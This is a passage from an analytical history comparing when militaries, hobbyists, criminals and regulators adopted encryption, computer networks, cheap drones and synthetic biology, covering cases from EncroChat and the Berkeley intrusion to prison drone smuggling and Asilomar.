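Some criminals paid for encryption before it became standard. The Canadian company Phantom Secure, founded in 2008, sold BlackBerry phones fitted with PGP e-mail and stripped of their cameras, microphones and ordinary internet access. UNODC's *United States of America v. Ramos* gives the price as $2,000 to $3,000 for six months. Estimates of the number of phones in use range from 7,000 to more than 20,000, about half of them in Australia. Police in three countries said that they knew of no legitimate user. They would not have been looking for law-abiding customers,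 but there were probably few such customers, because the company accepted new buyers only on a referral from an existing one. In 2019 a court sentenced the chief executive, Vincent Ramos, to nine years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice called his conviction the first in the United States of a company's chief for knowingly supplying drug traffickers with encrypted communications.

EncroChat, a larger European rival, charged about €1,000 for a phone and €1,500 for a six-month subscription. French and Dutch investigators broke into the network and read messages until 13 June 2020, when the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away (Eurojust, 2020). The investigators obtained more than 115 million conversations from an estimated 60,000 users, and police worldwide had made 6,558 arrests by June 2023, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat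 communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023).

The third network, ANOM, in effect belonged to the police. American University's *Operation Trojan Shield* explains that the FBI recruited an insider during the Phantom Secure case and used that person as the front for a new phone company. Distributors advertised the phones as "Built by criminals for criminals". The U.S. Department of Justice's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty* lists the results as more than 12,000 devices, over 300 criminal groups, 27 million messages and about 1,200 arrests.

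PGP had been free since 1991, but it took effort to use. The phone companies did that work for their customers and charged for it. Under the adoption rule, this replaced a skill requirement with a price that large drug traffickers could easily pay. But police who got into one company's system could read all its customers' messages. The figures are available only because police got in, and nobody knows how many people used networks that the police never penetrated.

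### Which technology is being dated?

Criminals appear as early or late adopters in this history depending on what counts as one technology. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), a study of the international lists that guide export controls, argues that how people define a technology depends as much on their social relations as on its physical features. The same is true of the definitions historians use when they work out the order of adopters.

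If the technology is codes in general, the dates match the claimed order exactly. Armies used codes in antiquity. Hobbyists were solving them by about 1840, when Edgar Allan Poe invited newspaper readers to send in ciphers. The Coast Guard first intercepted a smuggling message in 1925, and the Munitions List covered cryptography from 1954. The date for criminals is weak, however, because it marks when the Coast Guard started listening, and criminals had surely written in code before then.

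For public-key methods, the order depends on whether the 1954 export rule counts as regulatory action. If it does, regulators were first and three of the six paired claims fail. If only a rule that names public-key methods counts, regulators acted in the late 1990s, when export rules limited RSA keys to 512 bits. Criminals were using PGP by 1996, so the claimed order holds, though criminals and regulators acted at almost the same time. The definition of regulatory action used so far fits the later date better, because the 1954 rule covered all cryptography. The earlier date is more useful to anyone asking whether a government still has time to act, since investigators pursued Zimmermann under the 1954 rule without needing a new one.

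Encrypted phone networks for gangs show a third order of adoption, with criminals first and no use by militaries or hobbyists. New South Wales, Australia, responded in 2022 with a law that lets courts ban particular people from possessing such phones. Criminals come first here by definition, however, because the networks were sold only to them, and Phantom Secure was built mainly from BlackBerry phones and PGP encryption, which had both been in ordinary use for years. Public-key methods are best suited to a fair comparison because every class of actor could have used them for its own purposes.

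The table also gives dates for codes in general, because it would otherwise leave out the smugglers. Academics, who are not among the four classes, published public-key methods in 1976, and firms were selling products that used them by the end of the 1980s.

| Actor class | Codes: first use | Codes: routine use | Public-key methods: first use | Public-key methods: routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
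| Militaries, including signals intelligence | Antiquity | First World War at the latest | Invented 1970–1974; in service by 1987 | Late 1980s |
| Hobbyists | By about 1840 | Nineteenth century | 1991, with PGP | Mid-1990s |
| Criminals | By December 1925 | 1928–1930 | By 1996 | From about 2008 in gangs that bought special phones; after 2015 more widely |
| Regulators (binding rules) | 1954 | Licensing from 1954 | 1954 under the general rule; late 1990s by name | Licensing throughout, looser from 2000 |

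## The internet and the need for victims online

The US defence department paid for the network that grew into the internet, so the internet is the usual example of a military invention that civilians got later. The network's builders published their work as they went along, unlike GCHQ's mathematicians, who had to keep theirs secret, so the dates are fairly clear. The disagreement is about what counts as military use.

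### Paying for ARPANET and using it

The US defence department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) funded ARPANET, which connected computers at distant sites so that researchers could use one another's machines. According to DARPA's *ARPANET* (2025), the first signal travelled from the University of California, Los Angeles, to the Stanford Research Institute on 29 October 1969. The next two sites were also universities.

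*Brief History of the Internet* (1997), by Leiner, Cerf and colleagues who helped to build ARPA's network, calls it a "false rumor" that the network was meant to survive a nuclear war. The rumour began with a separate study at the RAND Corporation, where Paul Baran worked out how messages split into blocks could be routed through a damaged network. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* (1997), the Air Force paid for Baran's study and in 1965 wanted to build the system. Although the Air Force had the motive and the money, the project died because the job would have gone to the Defense Communications Agency, which Baran and some senior officials thought incompetent to do it.

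ARPANET did have military aims. *A History of the ARPANET* (1981) lists more productive research as a goal but also describes an intention to change how the whole defence department used computers. Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that built the network's switching computers, wrote it for DARPA, which had good reason to stress the military benefits. In the early years the company's engineers dealt mostly with civilian officials, though one engineer, Severo Ornstein, joked about pinning a "Resistance" badge on a colonel.

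Use is a better test of adoption than funding, because armed forces have funded a great deal of university science that soldiers never used. That puts first use in 1971, when the US military's worldwide command system began testing its own ARPANET-type network. By 1975, ARPANET itself carried so much military traffic that the Defense Communications Agency took it over.

The armed forces got a separate network, MILNET, when the agency split ARPANET. NetForecast's *Fortieth Anniversary of an Internet Milestone* (2023) dates the split to noon on 4 October 1983, though some histories give 1984, when the work was finished. MILNET took 68 of the 113 nodes, so most of the network was military by then. The year 1983 is a good date for routine military use, but the military first used the network earlier. University researchers were about two years ahead of the military.

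### Hobbyists on the telephone

Hobbyists built their own networks. In Chicago, Ward Christensen and Randy Suess, two members of a computer club, started a bulletin board, a home computer that answered the telephone and let callers leave messages for each other. History of Information's *Ward Christensen Founds the Computerized Bulletin Board System, the First Dial-UP CBBS* gives its opening date as 16 February 1978. Community Memory had offered something similar in Berkeley in 1973, but only on terminals wired up around the town. Usenet, a set of discussion groups that passed between computers over telephone lines, followed in 1979 and 1980. It is weaker evidence of hobbyists building networks, because graduate students started it and most of its early users were at universities or research laboratories.

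Bulletin boards and Usenet did not originally run over the internet, which private individuals could not lawfully join until companies began selling access in 1989. ARPANET had a discussion group for science-fiction fans, but they were on the network because of their jobs. Some outsiders broke in. In November 1983, Stanford computer scientist Reid (1983) explained to colleagues in *the breakin* what had happened when a 19-year-old got into the university's machines. Journalist Katie Hafner recalls in Red Hat's *Invisible Intruders* that the idea of wanting to break into a computer was "stunning" at the time.

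Militaries adopted computer networks seven years before hobbyists did, or two years before if Community Memory counts as a hobbyist network. Hobbyists were probably the first to break into other people's computers, which this section calls intrusion. Intelligence services may have been doing it secretly, but no public evidence shows that they started earlier.

### The intruder at Berkeley

In August 1986 an accounting program at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California failed to balance because somebody had created an account with no billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Clifford Stoll, an astronomer looking after the laboratory's computers, and his colleagues let the intruder in and printed out every keystroke. Over ten months they watched him try about 450 computers, mostly at military bases and defence contractors, and get into more than 30.

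The intruder was patient but not brilliant. He used weaknesses that others had already documented, and common passwords got him into about one machine in twenty. Only five of the sites he tried told the laboratory that they had noticed him. If so few sites noticed or reported an intruder this persistent, many earlier intrusions probably went unrecorded.

The laboratory invented files about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, to keep the intruder connected long enough for a telephone trace. He read them for more than an hour, and technicians traced the call to Germany. A few months later, a stranger in the United States wrote to the fictitious secretary named in the files to ask for more documents. Stoll concluded that this was attempted espionage.

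In March 1989 the West German police arrested several young hackers who had been selling passwords, software and documents to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, through a contact in East Berlin. They had earned about 90,000 Deutschmarks. A court convicted three of them of espionage in 1990 and suspended their sentences.

These men belong to three actor classes. They started as hobbyists who explored networks for fun, and became criminals when they began to sell what they stole. They were also working for an intelligence service. If the KGB counts as military, as GCHQ did in the case of cryptography, their break-ins are also the earliest well-documented military intrusions, and they provide the adoption date for both criminals and militaries.

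Stoll's team could not have learned from the printouts of keystrokes who was paying the intruder. They first suspected a student prankster from the nearby university, and continued to suspect one even when the intruder chose German passwords.

### Laws aimed at trespassers

Police had little interest in the Berkeley case until the laboratory could show a financial loss. One common reply, in Stoll's words, was "That's an interesting problem, but it's not our bailiwick." The FBI took more interest as new criminal laws came into force.

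Legislators had acted before there was much theft to punish. Florida passed a computer crime law in 1978, and nearly every American state had one by the time of Stoll's article. Congress followed in October 1984, making it a federal crime to enter certain computers without permission, chiefly those holding government secrets or financial records. Teenagers had prompted the law. In 1983 a group from Milwaukee got into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and the film *WarGames* showed a schoolboy nearly starting a nuclear war from his bedroom. A House committee mentioned the film in its report on the bill. In 1986 Congress widened the law to cover computer fraud, deliberate damage and trade in passwords.

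Robert Tappan Morris, the first famous defendant under the 1986 Act, had not tried to make money either. On 2 November 1988 Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It copied itself far more often than he had intended and brought much of the internet to a halt. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers comes from a guess that the program reached a tenth of the roughly 60,000 then connected. A jury convicted Morris in January 1990, and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

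Britain was slower to legislate. In the mid-1980s two men got into Prestel, an information service run by British Telecom, and looked at the Duke of Edinburgh's mailbox. Prosecutors had no suitable law, so they used one against forgery, but in 1988 the House of Lords ruled that it did not apply. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990.

These laws turned hobbyists into criminals even though their behavior hadn't changed. If "criminal" meant anyone who breaks a computer crime law, criminals could never precede regulators. The comparison only makes sense if criminals are people who use networks mainly for money, as defined earlier.

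### What thieves were waiting for

There was little to steal on the internet in the 1980s. The National Science Foundation, which paid for the main American long-distance links from the mid-1980s, banned traffic "not in support of Research and Education". DARPA credits a commercial e-mail service that connected in 1989 with opening the way for others. The foundation allowed commerce in 1991 and stopped funding its links in April 1995, leaving private companies to carry the traffic. The first bank to operate wholly over the internet opened later that year.

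The effect of a growing population can be put roughly as

**income = people reached × share deceived × average loss**

Suppose that a fraudulent message deceives one person in 10,000 and costs each victim $100; both figures are invented. In 1988, with perhaps ten users on each of 60,000 computers, it would have deceived 60 people and earned $6,000, if they had had any way to pay. It would have earned $160,000 from the 16 million people online at the end of 1995, and $3.6 million from the 360 million online in 2000. Writing the message takes about the same effort each time, so a fraud that isn't worth attempting in one decade can become profitable in the next because more people are online, even if the criminal is no more skilled.

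The timing of these frauds fits the formula. America Online, a company that sold internet access and e-mail to households, grew from about one million members in 1994 to five million in early 1996. During those years, people began posing as the company in messages that asked members for their passwords, a trick known as "phishing" by 1996. Many of the early phishers were teenagers who only wanted free accounts. Stealing card numbers became more important as more people shopped online.

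A thief who can move a bank's money electronically needs only one victim. In 1978, the year of the first dial-up bulletin board, a consultant named Stanley Rifkin learned a Los Angeles bank's transfer code and stole $10.2 million with a telephone call. In 1994, Vladimir Levin and accomplices working from St Petersburg got into Citibank's system for corporate customers and tried to move more than $10 million. The bank recovered all but about $400,000. Neither man used the public internet or had to wait for millions of people to go online. Thieves always need money they can reach, but they need large numbers of users mainly when they steal a little from each.

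Petty crime also existed before 1984. Bulletin board users swapped stolen telephone and credit-card codes, often because their hobby depended on expensive long-distance calls. If even these petty crimes count as first use, criminals may have started at the same time as Congress acted, or slightly earlier. Routine, profitable crime still came about ten years after the first federal law, though the true gap may be somewhat shorter because banks prefer to keep their losses quiet.

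### From skilled individuals to services

Early intruders usually had to understand the systems they attacked. Hughes and colleagues describe how, in the 1990s, the underground came to resemble a craft, with a small elite and many apprentices who ran other people's tools without knowing how they worked. Some skilled hackers began to sell their tools. Buyers struggled to use them, so a second trade developed to help these customers. Eventually sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the result, a model known as cybercrime as a service.

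Since the 2000s, different groups have specialised in different steps of cybercrime. Some break into computers, others rent out networks of hijacked machines, and low-paid staff with almost no technical skill do much of the routine work. Phone companies such as EncroChat provided a similarly specialised service to drug gangs.

Shadowcrew, an online market for stolen card numbers and forged documents, had about 4,000 members when the US Secret Service closed it in 2004. Prosecutors said its members had traded at least 1.5 million card numbers and caused losses of over $4 million. A market of that size is clear evidence of routine use. But the losses came to less than $3 per card number, if both figures are roughly right, which suggests that the main difficulty was turning the numbers into cash.

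### Military units for intrusion

Armed forces organised for computer intrusion at about the same time as the phishers did. The US Air Force formed an information warfare squadron in 1995, though much of its work was defensive. The Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks in 1998, and US Cyber Command, which also carries out attacks, followed in 2009. Intelligence services had almost certainly been breaking into foreign computers for years. The KGB's purchases show that by 1986 it wanted the results of such break-ins and was willing to leave the work to hobbyists.

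For networks in general, militaries, hobbyists and regulators arrived in the claimed order. Only criminals are out of place, because organised crime for profit came after the law. Intrusion fits the order much less well. Hobbyists were first, and Congress acted before any publicly known military use, so at least two of the six claims fail. A third fails if petty code theft does not count as criminal adoption.

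| Actor class | First use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Militaries, for communication | 1971, in a command-system trial | 1983, with MILNET |
| Militaries and intelligence services, for intrusion | 1986, through hackers paid by the KGB | Mid-1990s onwards; probably earlier in secret |
| Hobbyists, for communication | 1973 or 1978; 1989 for lawful access to the internet | Early 1980s, on bulletin boards |
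| Hobbyists, for intrusion | By 1983 | Mid-1980s |
| Criminals, for money | Early 1980s for stolen codes; 1986 for the sales to the KGB | Mid-1990s for phishing; early 2000s for organised markets |
| Regulators (binding rules) | 1978 in Florida; 1984 federally; 1990 in Britain | From 1986 in the United States |

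## Drones and the fall in price

Armies adopted expensive drones (aircraft with no pilot on board) very early but were surprisingly late to adopt cheap ones. If flying bombs and toys with cameras are counted as one technology, drones seem to fit the claimed order better than codes or computer networks do. Armed forces tested drones in the First World War, hobbyists flew radio-controlled models by the 1930s, smugglers followed around 2010, and the United States made its main rules for small drones in 2015 and 2016.

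### Flying bombs and targets

Britain's Royal Flying Corps tested radio-controlled aircraft in 1917, and the few serious histories count these as the first drones, according to The Sunday Post's *Something in the air*. That year Charles Kettering, an inventor in Ohio, designed a pilotless plane nicknamed the Bug, which flew for a preset time and then fell with 180 pounds of explosive. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Kettering Aerial Torpedo “Bug”* records that the manufacturer built fewer than 50 before the Armistice and that none saw combat. If a trial counts as use, as it did for computer networks, armed forces first used drones in 1917.

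Routine use of drones began with target practice. Anti-aircraft gunners had to train on cloth sleeves that aircraft towed only in straight lines. In 1935 Britain started producing the Queen Bee, an unmanned version of the de Havilland Moth biplane, according to History Hit's *When Were the First Military Drones Developed*.

The American equivalent grew out of a hobby. Reginald Denny, a British-born film star and former Royal Flying Corps gunner, flew radio-controlled models between acting jobs and opened a model shop on Hollywood Boulevard in 1934. The next year he showed the US Army a radio-controlled balsa and plywood plane, which crashed during the demonstration. The Army bought 53 drones after three more designs. *When Model Airplanes First Went to War* (Maxwell, 1992) dates that purchase to after November 1939 and counts 14,891 target drones built for the Army and Navy from 1941 to 1945.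 A history hosted by Monash University instead dates the first contract to 1938, at $600 a drone.

Maxwell, a wartime drone technician, was writing for model flyers, who would enjoy this story, but the US Air Force's museum also says the Army's targets were based on radio-controlled models. Hobbyists were therefore supplying ideas to armed forces decades before the "spin-in" that SIPRI dates to the 1990s. The military also influenced the hobby, since Denny had learned about aerial gunnery during his military service.

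Armed forces later used drones for surveillance and attack. American reconnaissance drones flew more than 3,000 missions over South-East Asia during the Vietnam War. By the end of 2001, the United States was also firing missiles from Predators, which, like the earlier drones, were too expensive for any hobbyist.

### Cheap sensors and easy flying

In 2007 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, built an autopilot out of Lego with his children. At the time, the aerospace industry built most drones, for military customers, according to the Linux Foundation's *Dronecode*. Anderson started DIY Drones, a website for amateurs, and he and two collaborators created ArduPilot, autopilot software that anyone can download and change for free.

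An autopilot must know where the aircraft is and which way it is tilting. Every smartphone has sensors that measure the same things, so phone buyers paid for most of the improvement in these sensors. A single chip at just under $20 replaced six chips that had cost about $60, according to Microsoft's *Smartphones, sensors and the age of domestic drones*. Some of the technology passed from the military to civilians in the usual way, because the autopilots relied on the American military's satellite positioning system.

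By March 2013 Anderson's business was selling a complete autopilot for $129. Tobe (2013), in *Chris Anderson; Marc Raibert and Steven Cousins at Engadget Expand Event*, contrasted the company's 40,000 drones with the US military's 7,500. The 40,000 figure came from the seller and may include autopilots that never flew. Most of the military's drones were Ravens, hand-launched planes that weighed only about two kilograms but cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

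Flying a drone still took skill. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI launched the Phantom, a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) that worked straight out of the box. DJI's launch announcement (2013) gives the price as $679, half that of rival machines that buyers had to solder together.

| Year | Drone | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Canadian surveillance drone supplied to Libyan rebels | $100,000–150,000 |
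| Before 2013 | Quadcopter needing assembly | About $1,360 |
| 2013 | DJI Phantom, camera not included | $679 |
| 2013 | DJI Phantom 2 Vision, with camera | $1,199 |
| 2016 | DJI Phantom 4 | $1,400 |

The price falls about a hundredfold in two years between the first row and the fourth, but this comparison exaggerates the drop because the Canadian company built its drone for soldiers and police. Among consumer models the price rose, and Fortune (2016) noted that the Phantom 4 was expensive in a market where prices were generally falling. In terms of the adoption rule, the Phantom halved the price of a quadcopter but reduced the skill needed to fly one almost to nothing. Global sales of commercial drones rose from 128,000 in 2013 to 1.14 million in 2015.

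### Smugglers

In January 2009 or shortly before, guards at Elmley prison in England saw a radio-controlled helicopter fly over the wall carrying a small load underneath. They suspected it was delivering drugs or a phone, according to Gizmodo's *R/C Helicopter Used to Smuggle Contraband Into Prison*, but they searched and found nothing. This is the earliest such delivery on record, but later accounts often miss it. When a Phantom drone carrying drugs and phones crashed at Bedford prison in March 2015, Rao (2015), in *Drone used to smuggle drugs, weapons crashes into UK prison wall*, called it the first of its kind.

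Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, date the first detected drone smuggling to 2011. Smugglers were already using drones routinely a year or two before most people had heard of consumer drones. From 2012 to mid-2014, American drug agents detected an average of 150 drug-carrying flights a year over the Mexican border.

Flying contraband into prisons by drone became a business. Northamptonshire Police (2026) describe a group that made deliveries "to order" to two English prisons in 2021 and 2022. One intercepted package held heroin and cannabis worth £37,700 at prison prices. Years earlier, prison analysts quoted in The Independent's *Drones operated by criminal gangs used to deliver drugs* had said a suitable drone cost under £1,000, so one successful flight could pay for dozens of lost drones. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,712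 drone incidents in the year to March 2025. The Ministry of Justice's *Prisons* (2025) warns that a rising count may reflect more focused reporting, but even if the figure were badly inflated, there would still be several incidents a day.

Gangs were slower to use drones as weapons than for smuggling. In July 2018 somebody landed a drone carrying two disabled grenades and a threatening message at the home of a Mexican state's public safety secretary. The Mexican army counted 260 bombings by cartel drones in the first eight months of 2023. A gang can smuggle with any drone that can carry a parcel, but to bomb someone it also needs explosives and a reason to use them instead of a gun.

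Japanese farmers were spraying rice fields with unmanned helicopters by the 1990s, so the NZ Herald's assertion that smugglers made the first commercial use of drones is wrong.

### American rules and the first crimes

Private drone flying in the United States was always at least loosely regulated. Anderson explained in *How I Accidentally Kickstarted the Domestic Drone Boom* (2012) that amateurs were supposed to stay below 400 feet, keep the aircraft in sight and avoid making money from it. The height limit was only official advice, issued in 1981, and the ban on commercial flying came from a 2007 policy notice. In March 2014 an administrative judge threw out a fine against a commercial flyer because that notice was not binding. An appeals board reinstated the case in November, relying on a general rule against reckless flying.

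In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced the first binding federal rules written for small private drones, requiring owners to register any drone heavier than 250 grams. In August 2016 a second set of rules let businesses fly small drones without individual permission. Registration came about four years after the first detected smuggling and almost seven years after the Elmley flight.

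This is weaker support for "regulators last" than it looks, because the FAA was worried about aircraft collisions and the number of new owners, not about smugglers, who were already breaking drug laws. The 2016 rules also mainly relaxed existing restrictions. Until then, a farmer who wanted to pay someone to photograph a field needed special permission, so the law delayed honest firms more than criminals, who flew without it.

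Fortune (2015) reported that American rules for commercial drones lagged behind the rest of the world. Britain had binding rules for small unmanned aircraft by January 2010, with extra limits on those carrying cameras. British regulators therefore acted before the first known smugglers, unless the suspected Elmley delivery is counted.

### The Islamic State's drone programme

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Iraq and Syria from 2014, was the first violent group to use consumer drones on a large scale. It used them to film propaganda in 2014. In October 2016, an explosive hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters who had gone to inspect it. This was the group's first known success with a drone as a weapon. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, estimates that by the spring of 2017 the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone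 bombings a month.

That estimate may be far too low. It probably leaves out attacks that nobody filmed or reported. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues write of dozens of small bombings a day during the battle for Mosul, and a soldier near Raqqa told French journalists to expect 15 or 16 a day in that sector alone. Military officials believed that the bombs had killed more than a dozen people, which is few even if the lower estimate is right. The drones affected the fighting more than the death toll suggests. An American general recalled a 24-hour period in early 2017 when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped.

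Rassler attributes the programme's growth to simple designs, a wide supply chain and bureaucracy. The group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, often through small firms run by supporters. Pilots filled in a four-page form for each mission, with checklists and a space for comments. The group also controlled cities, so it had factories and room to practise.

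Few other terrorists had those advantages. RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) argued that the Islamic State might not be able to do elsewhere what it could do in its own region. This proved mostly correct. As the group lost its cities, reported sightings of its drones fell to seven in September 2017, although anyone could still buy the same quadcopters in a shop.

### A four-stage curve for violent groups

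Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues fit this history into a general pattern. They propose that violent groups outside governments tend to adopt consumer technology in four stages:

1. **Early adoption.** A group tries the technology and mostly fails.
2. **Iteration.** Companies improve the product for ordinary customers, and the group benefits from the improvements.
3. **Breakthrough.** The group's success rate rises sharply.
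4. **Competition.** Companies and governments develop countermeasures, with an uncertain outcome.

For drones, the first stage ran from 1994 to 2005. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had as much as $1.5 billion and members trained in physics and chemistry, yet it crashed the remote-controlled helicopter it hoped to use to spread nerve gas. In 2002, supporters of a Pakistani militant group bought equipment with an advertised range of five miles and complained to the seller that the signal dropped out after 200 metres. The paper dates the iteration stage to 2005–2014 and the breakthrough to 2014, the year after DJI's Phantom drone went on sale. In the competition stage, DJI programmed its drones not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria, but users soon found ways round the restriction. By 2018, manufacturers were offering 235 different systems for detecting or stopping drones.

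The contrast between Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State is good evidence for the second stage. Aum's money and scientific talent could not make up for the lack of a reliable drone, but much less technical groups succeeded once DJI sold one.

The paper's evidence on purchases is weaker. The Islamic State's buyers ordered components in 2014 and complete drones in 2015, which the paper interprets as a switch from home-made to commercial aircraft. But Rassler, whose research it cites, thinks the early components were probably for a project to counter American drones. Field investigators in Iraq did find other signs that the group moved from building drones to adapting commercial ones.

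The choice of cases is a bigger weakness. The curve is based on two, social media and drones, and the Islamic State is the main example in both. Both cases ended in a breakthrough, so they can't show how often violent groups try a technology and give up. Avant's objection to Cronin's choice of weapons applies more strongly here, since Cronin at least looked at some failures.

The paper mentions one possible failure, the remote-controlled car bomb. Such bombs have been technically feasible for years, but one analyst who tracks them found only a single successful use by the Islamic State in Iraq. The paper compares this with the state of drones ten years earlier. That comparison may be right, but if every failure counts as an early stage, no failure can be evidence against the curve. Some successes also fit the curve badly. Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen got their best drones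 from Iran and did not have to wait for a consumer market.

The paper describes the curve as a frequently repeated pattern, not a deterministic one, but two cases are too few to establish "frequently". The selection of cases is less of a problem for the paper's explanation of why violent groups depend on consumer products, because the failures of the 1990s and early 2000s support that explanation independently. The curve also can't be used to test whether hobbyists adopt before violent groups, because it starts from technologies that consumers are already buying.

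### Hobby drones in Ukraine

Armies could have bought DJI Phantoms in 2013 as easily as anyone else. Some units bought consumer drones, and by 2017 DJI's were the most widely used off-the-shelf drones in the US Army. That August the Army ordered its units to stop using them because of security concerns. The obstacles were procurement rules and worries about a Chinese supplier, not money. These are the kind of organisational barriers emphasised in adoption-capacity theory.

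Ukraine had a stronger motive. Volunteers began adapting hobby drones for its army in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. After the full-scale invasion in 2022, both sides used consumer quadcopters and small racing-style drones as everyday weapons. In February 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems.

The best-known example of hobby technology returning to war is Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025, when its security service launched 117 small drones at Russian air bases, including one base more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the cost at $600 to $1,000 per drone, or at most $117,000 for the whole fleet. Ukraine said it hit more than 40 aircraft, including bombers and radar planes, while American officials estimated that it hit about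 20 and destroyed about 10. Even by the lower estimate, Russia lost thousands of times more than the drones cost.

The drones reportedly used ArduPilot to stay stable in flight. The reports rest largely on video released after the attack, and Chatham House cautioned in *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) that the full details were not yet known. But Anderson wrote "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago" under footage of the strikes, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

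A hobbyist or a gang could not have done the same, because the operation required a state's intelligence service. Planning reportedly took more than 18 months and involved smuggling about 150 drones into Russia. The improvements made in Ukraine may still spread. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that they are lowering the barriers for violent groups, so a technology that passed from hobbyists to an army could now help terrorists.

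### Expensive drones and cheap drones

Militaries were the first to adopt large military drones. The later steps of the order hardly apply, because no hobbyist or criminal gang is known to operate anything like a Predator. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict exports of large unmanned aircraft, so regulators acted before private groups had any. Hezbollah flew a military drone over Israel in 2004 because Iran chose to supply it, as the Soviet Union had chosen to share the AK-47.

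Hobbyists adopted cheap drones first, and criminals adopted them before armies did, which refutes two of the six claims. A third claim, that militaries adopt before regulators act, is false using the British date but true by about a year using the American one. The claim that hobbyists adopt before criminals is well supported, since people had flown radio-controlled models for about seventy years before anyone is known to have flown one into a prison.

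The table lists terrorists and insurgents separately from criminals. It groups Denny's targets with the military drones because the Army bought aircraft designed for its gunners.

| Actor class | Military drones: first use | Military drones: routine use | Hobby and consumer drones: first use | Hobby and consumer drones: routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militaries, including security services | 1917, in trials | From 1935 as targets; 1960s for reconnaissance | 2014, in Ukraine | From 2022 |
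| Hobbyists | None known | None known | 1930s for radio-controlled models; 2007 for home-built autopilots | By 2012; much wider after 2013 |
| Criminals | None known | None known | January 2009 (suspected); 2011 (detected) | 2012–2014 for border smuggling; by 2021 for prison deliveries; by 2023 for cartel bombings |
| Terrorists and insurgents | 2004, by Hezbollah | By 2019, by the Houthis | 1994, a failed attempt; 2014 for filming; 2016 for a fatal attack | Early 2017 |
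| Regulators (binding rules) | 1987, on exports | 1990s | By January 2010 in Britain; December 2015 in US federal rules | From 2016 in the United States |

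## Synthetic biology and the limits of hands-on skill

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of living things with new functions. It takes more hands-on skill than flying a drone, which by 2013 anyone could do straight out of the box. Laboratories can now order DNA much as people order drones, but they still have to get it into a living cell, keep the cell alive and find out whether the change worked. Criminals have adopted encryption, computer networks and cheap drones, but nobody has confirmed any criminal use of synthetic biology.

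Synthetic biology grew out of the genetic engineering of the early 1970s, when biochemists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University published the technique in 1972, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put foreign genes into a common gut bacterium, which copied them as it multiplied. Genetic engineers at first had to take genes from existing organisms, but synthetic biologists can also write a sequence on a computer and have a company manufacture it. In 2002 scientists in New York State built a working poliovirus from manufactured DNA, without starting from a natural virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that one of the scientists described the work as a warning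 about terrorism.

### Rules before any harm

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned Berg to object to a planned experiment. Berg's group wanted to use genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and Pollack feared that the genes might end up in human gut bacteria. Berg put the experiment on hold. Three years later, he and other leading scientists publicly asked their colleagues to stop some kinds of recombinant DNA research until they understood the risks. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it.

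In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how they agreed on terms for resuming recombinant DNA research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in America, issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. These assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work. At the middle of three levels of biological containment, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

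Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, stresses in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the agency's rules for recombinant DNA research were "guidelines, not regulations". The NIH could withhold money from a university that ignored them but had no power over a private company. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could cover all American research. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills that term, scientists lobbied against them, and none passed.

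On 7 February 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, voted 9–0 to make the NIH guidelines compulsory for every recombinant DNA experiment in the city. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) set a fine of $200 a day, allowed the health commissioner to close an offending laboratory and banned the most hazardous experiments. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that no federal, state or local proposal of the 1970s became law. Eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws, according to Cambridge Day. From 1978 Britain required laboratories nationwide to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work.

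Regulators acted early partly because the scientists had asked for rules, and because most of those scientists depended on one funder. Regulators and scientists were also worried about accidents. The organisers of Asilomar left biological warfare off the agenda, so the meeting is poor evidence that governments can anticipate deliberate misuse.

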